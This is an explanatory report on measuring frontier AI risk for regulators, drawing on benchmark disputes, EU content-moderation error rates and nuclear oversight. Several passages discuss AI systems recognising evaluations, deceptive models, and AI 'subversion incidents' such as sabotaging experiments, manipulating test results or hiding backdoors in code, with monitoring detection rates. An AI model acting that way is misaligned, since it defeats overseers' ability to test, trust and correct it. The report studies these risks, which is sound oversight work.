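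Capability scores are good indicators partly because outsiders with access to a model can repeat the tests. Their main weakness is that they don't measure how much harm a model's capabilities will lead to. American aviation rules limit risk directly, by capping the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI developers mostly set limits on capability instead, and that these limits often neglect outside factors such as who might attack. For example, a model's virology score would stay the same if the number of capable criminals doubled. Capability scores also reveal little about some other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

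Even so, a capability score is a better indicator of catastrophic misuse than a refinery's injury rate is of explosions. A refinery where nobody slips can still explode, but a model that cannot help with a weapon is not dangerous in that respect.

Propensity is harder to test because real work in an AI company tends to be longer and messier than a test, developers may train models on the test, and some models recognise when they are being tested. A low rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the test was poor. This problem is worst for deceptive models, which regulators would most like to find.

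The obvious way to improve a bad result on a safeguard test is to fix the weakness, so these tests come closest to what Hopkins recommends. But testers can only try attacks they know about, and blocking every attack on last year's list doesn't show that a model will resist a new one.

Incident counts describe real events, so they avoid the problem of artificial tests, but a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more. If a regulator treats a high count as a sign of a bad company, staff may stop reporting. The Texas City safety plan listed as a risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Oversight indicators resemble Tier 4 of the pyramid and share its weakness, since each company defines its own procedures and keeps the records.

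### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces new AI systems, and benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much. Automation could speed up work on dangerous capabilities more than work on safety. It could also affect the "oversight gap", which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap could grow if AI systems produce more code than people can review, or shrink if they are more reliable than people or help check each other's work.

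The paper proposes 14 metrics and judges how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. Sensitive results might reveal commercial secrets, expose security weaknesses or embarrass the company. The table shows these judgements, with the four candidates for confidential reporting to governments in bold.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
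| AI performance compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of deliberate test sabotage that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Results of misalignment tests, such as tests for sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
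| **AI use in high-stakes decisions** | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| **Attempts by AI systems to subvert research** | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
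| **Distribution of computing power across activities** | Moderate to high | High |
| **Capital share of research spending** | High | Moderate |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Governments need to do little to get companies to report several of the easier metrics. Companies already publish good benchmark results to attract customers and staff, although they may leave out bad ones. The four candidates for confidential reporting are more sensitive, so companies are less likely to volunteer them.

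To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, researchers would complete a survey when the company decides, for example, to start a large training run or release a model. They would record whether AI had suggested the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as low to moderate, but elsewhere list it among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight. Handing out the survey would be easy, but agreeing on which decisions count as high-stakes would be harder.

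A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research at the company, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or hiding a backdoor in code. The company would record when and how it caught the attempt, and how much damage the system did or could have done. It would also judge whether the system was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood its instructions. This may be hard to tell, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading.

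The distribution of computing power shows how much of it a company uses for training, experiments, serving customers and running AI systems for its own staff. If internal use grows faster than customer use, research is probably becoming more automated, whereas growth in both may only mean the company is expanding. Companies already track their computing power closely, but they don't all sort it into the same categories.

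The capital share is the simplest of the four:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing, so its capital share is 80%. The next year it spends $18 billion out of $20 billion, and the share rises to 90%. AI systems may have taken over work from researchers, or the company may have trained a much larger model. How the company divides its computing power helps to show which happened. If internal AI systems went from using 10% of it to 40%, automation is a likely explanation. If most of the added computing power went to training, the larger model is probably the reason.

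Other metrics also need to be read alongside a second one. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if companies used AI more in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work also became more common. More use of a reliable system is less worrying. But the defect rate is not one of the four metrics they suggest for governments. Officials who received only those four would know that companies were using AI more in high-stakes decisions, but not whether defects were becoming more common.

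Counts of subversion incidents are also hard to interpret alone. Suppose a company catches 20 attempts in one year, and its monitoring detects half of all deliberate sabotage in tests, so the real number of attempts might be about 40. The next year the company catches 30 attempts, but better monitoring now detects 90% of test sabotage, which suggests a total of about 33. The reported count has risen by half while the estimated total has fallen. These estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as the ones in the tests, which they may not be. A government that collects incident counts should therefore ask for the detection rate as well.

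Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive industry-wide totals instead of figures for each company, to protect secrets. Totals would show how fast research is becoming automated, but they would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular company needs attention. BP's executives had this problem when their figures combined several refineries. Confidential reports on each company would be better for a regulator that can keep them secure.

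The metrics have limits even when used together. Many are lagging indicators, so by the time they look alarming, much of the automation will already have happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Progress may also be uneven. If people are still needed for one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, automating everything else might not speed up progress much. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

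### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

BP tracked the leaks at Texas City without a plan to deal with the rising number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each key risk indicator with a key control indicator to prevent this. The risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, and is often a model's score on a dangerous task. The control indicator is a proxy for how well the protections work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold and the control indicator hasn't reached its own, the developer must pause development until it does.

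In one fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain level 3 on a published scale of security against model theft. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That 1% limit is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk people have decided to accept. The risk tolerance and the risk threshold, here the 60% score, together determine the required level of control.

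Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that the only danger is that criminals steal the model:

yearly risk = chance of theft × chance that the thieves cause $500 million in damage

If a model that scores 60% would give thieves a 10% chance of causing that much damage, the developer must keep the chance of theft below 10% a year to keep the overall risk below 1% a year (10% × 10%). If a stronger model would give them a 25% chance, the chance of theft must stay below 4%. The security standard therefore has to rise with capability, even though the tolerance stays the same.

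Theft is only one route to harm, so the framework has three kinds of control indicator. Containment indicators cover security. Deployment indicators cover misuse and accidents, and could include the number of successful jailbreaks each month. Assurance indicators would provide evidence that a model is safe even though it is capable of causing harm. One possible indicator is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. When the paper came out in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance of this kind for large language models.

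Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. They also want developers to monitor outside changes, such as criminals using AI more, which would partly address the complaint that capability scores don't measure the threat.

Pairing makes it clear what a developer has to do about a bad result, but the numbers that connect the two indicators are much less certain than a benchmark score. The framework would get them from detailed models of how harm could happen and from surveys of experts, and it acknowledges that establishing these links is still difficult. In the example above, if thieves had a 30% chance of causing the damage instead of the estimated 10%, a developer could meet its security threshold exactly and still run three times the accepted risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),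 which uses the same terms to assess developers' safety policies, recommends adding safety margins to thresholds because dangerous capabilities could emerge unexpectedly. A margin would also partly protect against bad estimates, though a developer would need some idea of how wrong the estimates could be to decide how large the margin should be.

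## Turning test results into comparable figures

The same test score often means different things depending on who runs the test, which is a problem for a rule that requires stronger security once a model scores 60% on a hacking test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that measure how well an AI system copes with something unfamiliar. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement from ARC Prize, the organisation that makes the test. Both scores are correct, but if a law had set a threshold at 80%, the model would have been above it with the adapted setup and below it with the standard one.

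ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but its makers document it unusually well, and testers make the same choices when they measure dangerous capabilities.

### Two setups, two scores

Each game gives the player a grid and some controls but no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A language model plays through software, usually called a harness, that passes it the state of the game, relays its moves and controls what information it keeps between moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter for OpenAI's models also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

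ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the previous model, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% score cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% score cost $26,000. OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, the best of the six adapter scores. Picking the best score makes little difference with the adapter, but on the standard harness the effort level can change the score by 45 points.

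OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played badly partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

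Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full capability. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, so it is safest to read a capability score as a minimum. Officials who worry about misuse should generally prefer the higher of two scores, since criminals will use whatever settings work best. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, accordingly calls for developers to consider the software and computing power that people might foreseeably combine with a model. Even a developer's own settings may not draw out a model's full capability. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

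A common setup seems fairer for comparing companies, although it can favour one of them by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already had. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all of a company's customers are acceptable, but a harness custom-made for the benchmark is not. Companies may then use different settings, which Chollet accepts "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

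ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter, but people mix them up. Many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still a very large increase. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists the 7.8% in the same column as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

### Other choices behind a score

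Changing the tasks can change the score even when the model and the harness stay the same. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize used for its official score. Holding tasks back makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, deliberately or not. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, so it differs from Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% in both the tasks and the harness used.

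Missing tasks can also make scores harder to compare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 46.3% to 53.7%. That wouldn't reverse the result, but the range is large compared with a 5.5-point lead. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

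A model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers tested. Companies produce successive versions, called checkpoints, during training, and can run each one at several levels of effort. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication. The ExploitBench score for the Sol model, for example, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure reflected an effort level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the setup and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Regulators have even more reason than customers to want this, because a two-point revision can move a model across a threshold and change the legal duties that apply.

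Scoring rules can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a model for playing economically as well as for finishing, so a model that wins after a great many moves gets less credit than one that wins quickly. With repeated attempts, the range of possible scores is huge. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI instead gave the share of questions that GPT-6.2 Astra got right on all five attempts, which was 62.5%. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and that the attempts are independent:

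any of five: 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%

all five: 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03%

In a hacking test, it makes sense to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, because one working attack is enough. A safeguard has to hold every time, so it is better to count its test as passed only if it holds on every attempt.

Companies often compare scores with human performance to make them easier to interpret, which involves more choices. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, whereas OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because somebody may solve each game even if nobody solves all of them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each task in the older ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize counted a task as solvable if at least two of them succeeded, even if the other eight failed. The baseline for moves in ARC-AGI-3 is the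 median among players who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels, which is more impressive than beating a typical member of the public.

### When a test finds no failures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a safety test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The 0% is more reassuring if it comes from a large number of trials.

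Suppose that a model fails at a true rate *p* and that testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1%. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may well be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. To rule out more than one failure per million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. This is also why it takes so many miles to show that a driverless car is safe. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 trials is compatible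 with a rate as high as 1.6%.

Extra trials are worth less when they resemble one another. If testers run 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always handles a given prompt in the same way, they have really run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the bound is 5.5%.

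Adversaries violate the independence assumption more seriously, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely encounter it, and a test with 300 random prompts would miss it 97% of the time. But an attacker who tries 10,000 varied prompts has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and post it online. For everyone who copies that prompt, the failure rate could be close to 100%. The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate over inputs like those in the test, not to the worst input, which is what attackers look for.

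People also start using models in new ways. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials were ordinary conversations and ten were long tasks in which the model controlled a computer. If customers later switch mainly to the long tasks, only those ten trials are of much use to a regulator, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. More trials of the same kind won't fix this, but more realistic tests and monitoring of real use would help. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of systems that act through software tools, Xu (2026) recommends reporting safety violations, cost and robustness along with the success rate, because randomness, faulty tools and repeated attempts all affect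 the results.

### Incidents need a denominator

Watching real use produces counts of incidents, which regulators cannot compare without knowing the exposure. Suppose that one developer reports 40 incidents and another reports ten. If customers ran 2 billion tasks with the first developer's models and 100 million with the second's, the rates are:

40 / 2,000 million = 0.02 per million tasks

10 / 100 million = 0.10 per million tasks

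A company with fewer incidents than another can still have five times the incident rate if its models are used much less. Comparing incident counts between years can mislead in the same way. If a company's incidents double while use of its models quadruples, its rate halves. The public still suffers twice as many incidents, so a regulator needs the count as well as the rate.

Refineries divide their accidents by hours worked, and nuclear plants divide their shutdowns by hours of operation. The right divisor for an AI developer is less obvious. Dividing incidents by users, conversations, tasks or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) could produce different rankings. On OpenAI's own test of long assignments, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra produced 22% fewer tokens than its predecessor, IBTimes UK reports. If the two models caused the same number of incidents per assignment,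 the newer one would have a 28% higher rate per token only because its output was shorter.

Counting tasks has a different drawback. A model that works alone for a day has many more chances to do harm than one that answers a single question, but each counts as having completed one task. It would probably be best to collect separate figures for conversations and autonomous work, and to measure the autonomous work in hours. Hours are also imperfect, since a faster model does more in an hour, but they would at least stop a day's unsupervised work from counting the same as a single answer.

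### Europe's experience with error rates

The EU already requires companies to report how often some of their automated systems make errors. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms must publish regular reports on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools, they must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but the article doesn't define accuracy or error. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

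That leaves a lot of room. Imagine a platform with a million posts, 10,000 of which break its rules. An automated filter removes 9,000 posts, of which 8,000 deserved it and 1,000 did not, and it misses another 2,000 that it should have removed. Users appeal against 300 removals and win 200 of the appeals. The platform could report any of these as its error rate:

| What the platform counts | Calculation | Error rate |
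|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, out of all posts | 3,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| Successful appeals, out of all removals | 200 / 9,000 | 2.2% |
| Wrong removals, out of all removals | 1,000 / 9,000 | 11.1% |
| Missed posts, out of all that broke the rules | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Successful appeals, out of all appeals | 200 / 300 | 66.7% |

A platform that chose to report accuracy could advertise 99.7%, but a filter that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the posts are fine. The figures based on appeals depend on how many users appeal. Most people probably want to know the share of harmful posts that the filter misses, but this is the hardest figure to measure, because the platform has to search for violations among the posts it left up.

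Platforms have struggled to report even simple counts consistently. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million moderation decisions with the platforms' own transparency reports. The eight largest social media platforms in the EU had submitted these decisions to a public database during its first 100 days. A substantial share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The study mainly concerns what platforms removed and why, which ought to be easier to report than how often their filters were wrong.

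The Commission later adopted common templates for the transparency reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. The templates standardise things like content categories and reporting periods, which makes reports much easier to compare. But two platforms' error rates still aren't comparable if one counts successful appeals and the other has staff recheck a random sample. Legislators who want comparable figures from AI developers should specify the formula and sampling method as well as the format.

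### Measurement standards in 2026

Such formulas are hard to write for frontier models because the tests are immature. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes safety benchmarks as still in development. Various groups are working on tests for the main dangers in the EU's code of practice, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

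Better benchmarks could change which models the EU treats as posing systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That number is relatively easy to check but only loosely related to danger, and the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks. Only models that reached a set level of capability, or were meant for high-risk fields, would have to undergo the more rigorous and expensive safety tests.

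This would save a lot of effort, but if poor elicitation in the capability test kept a dangerous model below the threshold, the model might never get the tests that would reveal the danger. This is a realistic risk, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. The code of practice similarly requires a full risk assessment before release but lets developers use lighter evaluations, which need not meet its full evaluation standards, at intervals during a model's life. Regulators should therefore know which kind of evaluation produced a figure before they compare it with another.

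Benchmarks can also stop being useful faster than officials can write standards around them. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Scores so close to the maximum can hardly show which model is better. Even a perfect score is limited evidence of broader ability. After the GPT-6 Astra results, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model had reached general intelligence, since the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and the real world is messier.

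It seems better to standardise how companies describe their tests than to write any particular test into law. A description would need to give the tasks, the exact model, the harness, the effort level, the scoring rule and the number of trials. Much of this takes almost no effort to provide, but companies still leave some of it out. TNW reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark in the system card for GPT-6 Astra and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items". The published hallucination rate had moved from 4.2% to 2% and back within days of the launch. Without the number of items, outsiders can't tell whether a difference of that size is more than noise.

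## Thresholds and the responses they trigger

A regulator with comparable figures still has to decide which values should trigger action and what action to take. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has answered both questions more fully than most regulators. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, each plant's results determine how closely the NRC inspects it, and the agency has written down most of its responses in advance.

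Before then, senior managers met twice a year to identify the plants that worried them, and the NRC relied heavily on fines. The NRC's *ROP Framework*, a plain-language guide to the process, says that fines often came long after the violation and were much smaller than the cost of repairs. The NRC now mostly reserves fines for violations such as deliberately misreporting information or discriminating against workers who raise safety concerns.

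### How the process works

About three weeks after each quarter ends, power companies send the NRC their figures for indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, coolant leakage and performance in emergency drills. Inspectors provide the rest of the evidence and check that the companies have reported their indicators accurately. At least two inspectors are based at each site, and others visit. When they find a problem, the NRC assesses how much it matters for safety.

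Indicators and inspection findings share a scale of four colours: green, white, yellow and red, from best to worst. The NRC then looks up the plant's colours in a table called the Action Matrix. This is a simplified version of the one in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual issued in May:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green, apart from any white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspections |
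| 2 | Any other white results | The company analyses the causes, and inspectors review its analysis |
| 3 | One yellow | A deeper inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | A much broader inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, and an improvement plan with commitments that the NRC sets out in a letter |
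| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant safely | An order to shut down |

A plant cannot leave a column just by reporting better figures. If an indicator turns white and returns to green the next quarter, the NRC opens a substitute white finding, which stays open until inspectors are satisfied that the company has dealt with the causes. This is a good rule because one good quarter may be luck. A plant in Column 4 cannot leave, even after every finding is closed, until the company has carried out the commitments in the letter. According to the manual, real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters.

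The matrix leaves the NRC a lot of discretion over the worst-performing plants. No combination of colours automatically puts a plant in Column 5. In Column 4, the only regulatory action the NRC must take is to issue the letter, though it must also consider others, including a shutdown order.

Officials can also choose a stronger or weaker response than the one listed. The regional office must explain its reasons in a memo, which the agency's top staff official must approve and the NRC must publish. Officials can't use this procedure to move the plant to a different column, so the public can see both the listed response and the one the plant got.

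Detecting a decline is easier than reversing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, reviewed the first decade of the process and complained that reactors were "loitering" in the poorer columns. Even at its success story, the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, three reactors each spent more than four years of that decade outside Column 1.

### Where the colours begin

The NRC based most of its green/white thresholds on what plants normally achieve. For each indicator, staff took each plant's highest recorded value and chose a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. A white indicator therefore means that a plant is unusual, but not necessarily dangerous.

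The other two thresholds are based on risk where possible. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core. An indicator turns yellow at a value that would raise this chance by 10<sup>-5</sup> (1 in 100,000) per reactor-year, and red at a value that would raise it by 10<sup>-4</sup> (1 in 10,000). The United States has 95 reactors in the process. If all of them sat exactly at the yellow/red threshold, the added risk would be:

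95 × 10<sup>-4</sup> ≈ 0.01 core damage accidents per year

That is about one extra accident per century. The thresholds leave a margin, since even a red indicator is supposed to appear before the public faces undue risk.

To turn these risks into indicator values, analysts used computer models of 13 plants and results from 12 more models that power companies ran. For example, they increased the number of shutdowns in the models and recorded how much the estimated risk of core damage rose. Even large changes in some indicators barely affected the estimated risk, so staff had to find another basis for those thresholds.

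For unplanned shutdowns, the thresholds are 3, 6 and 25 per 7,000 hours of operation. Suppose that a reactor has four shutdowns in 8,000 hours:

4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5

The indicator is white. Seven shutdowns would give 6.1, which is yellow, and it would take 29 to reach red.

Small counts like these depend heavily on luck. If shutdowns happen at random, a reactor that averages one per 7,000 hours has about a 3% chance of at least four in 8,000 hours, which would turn it white. A reactor that averages two has only about a 20% chance. So a plant with twice the usual rate would stay green in four years out of five. The NRC could catch more of these plants by lowering the threshold, but it would also send inspectors to more plants that had just been unlucky.

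Many thresholds have little to do with calculated risk. In a 2009 NRC table, coolant leakage is rated white above 50% of the limit in the plant's operating rules and yellow above 100%. The table has no red level for leakage, because a plant that exceeded its limit would soon have to shut down anyway.

The threshold for emergency drills is somewhat arbitrary. NRC staff estimated from old inspection reports that plants had made the right decision 96% of the time. They subtracted 9.7 percentage points for normal variation, got about 87%, and rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that its method for calculating the 9.7 points may not have been rigorous. It expected a typical site to make about 120 of these decisions over two years. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary by chance) is only about 1.8 points, so a site that scored 91% would be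 doing much worse than normal but would still be rated green.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

When the NRC compared its indicators with its senior managers' ratings of 17 reactors, the indicators worked less well for average reactors than for very good or bad ones. The managers considered three reactors superior, four average (including Davis-Besse, in Ohio) and four in decline, and had put the other six on a watch list.

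On 7 March 2002, Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes, probably for several years, and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

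The oversight process had produced little sign of this. The NRC's *1Q/2000 Inspection Findings* lists a green finding, dated May 2000, about 300 gallons of water that workers drained to the wrong place. An inspection that ended on 31 March 2001, less than a year before the discovery, produced one finding, also green (NRC, 2001). GAO found that the NRC consistently considered FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably going on.

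The coolant leakage indicator was the most relevant to the problem, but the amount of leakage matters less than its source. A small leak through a crack in the reactor's pressure boundary can be much more serious than a larger one from a harmless source. A threshold at half the legal limit also triggers no response to a growing leak while it is still small. Afterwards, an NRC task force recommended better requirements for telling pressure boundary leaks apart from others. It also recommended that the NRC step up its involvement as unexplained leakage rose past set levels.

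Inspectors at the site had seen better evidence than the indicators provided. They knew about boric acid on the vessel's lid and air monitors clogged with it, and one of them had been shown the rust and acid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. But they didn't realise what these signs could mean and didn't fully report them. The good rating made things worse because it led to fewer inspections and questions. This is a serious weakness in any system that inspects good performers less, because the regulator has fewer chances to discover that a rating is too high.

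The NRC also had a chance to stop the reactor sooner. After another plant found cracked tubes, the agency asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they didn't need to. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but the two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

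The NRC had estimated the risk of letting the reactor run. GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low and ignored uncertainty, which was probably large enough to make the estimate questionable. Even this low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. The agency had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used guidance on changing a plant's licence and didn't always follow it.

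The NRC eventually gave the problem a red rating and set up a special oversight panel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The plant stayed shut for two years. GAO recommended that the NRC find more ways to spot problems early and write guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations. It had complained that a draft of GAO's report didn't give a balanced view of its actions (NRC, 2004).

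The Action Matrix can't fairly be blamed for everything that went wrong at Davis-Besse, because the oversight process was less than two years old and the corrosion had probably started before it. But the indicators didn't measure what was failing, and the people who saw it didn't know it was important.

### The changes of 2026

The NRC has revised the manual 27 times since April 2000, or about once a year. The latest revision makes it harder for a plant to reach Column 3. Previously, three white results in the same area of performance were enough. Now no number of white results can move a plant past Column 2, and white findings that a company identifies itself don't count.

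Gavrilas (2025), the NRC's top staff official, argued for these changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*. Ignoring white findings that companies identify themselves would encourage them to look for problems before a safety system is needed in an emergency. Inspectors would still check the repairs, though less thoroughly. No plant had reached Column 3 because of its combined white results since 2015. Congress and President Trump had also told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient.

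The first argument is quite strong, since a regulator that punishes companies for finding problems will hear about fewer of them. The second is weaker, because if no plant has reached Column 3 through white results in ten years, abolishing the rule would save hardly any inspection work. The NRC also changed its definition of poor performance in an area in December 2015, so the later record partly reflects the new definition.

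White results can add up to a substantial risk, too. The white band covers increases in core damage frequency of up to 10<sup>-5</sup>. Suppose that a plant has three unrelated problems, each of which adds half of that:

3 × 0.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 1.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

A single problem of that size would be rated yellow and put the plant in Column 3, but three smaller ones now leave it in Column 2. Gavrilas acknowledges that plants might stay in Column 2 longer than they should, delaying more rigorous oversight, but responds that the Column 2 inspection already expands when there are several white findings and that officials can depart from the matrix if they need to.

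Gavrilas also cites an NRC review that suggests small problems are worth adding up. The NRC sorts inspection findings by underlying cause, such as human error or a failure to fix known problems. Plants where many findings shared a cause were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within the next year. The NRC kept this programme in a simpler form, in which a plant now attracts attention if it has at least 20 findings about human performance in a year, or 12 about identifying and fixing problems.

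The NRC commissioners approved the changes in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). One commissioner supported ignoring white findings that companies identify themselves, but thought the agency should understand the cumulative effect of all the changes before deciding on some other elements.

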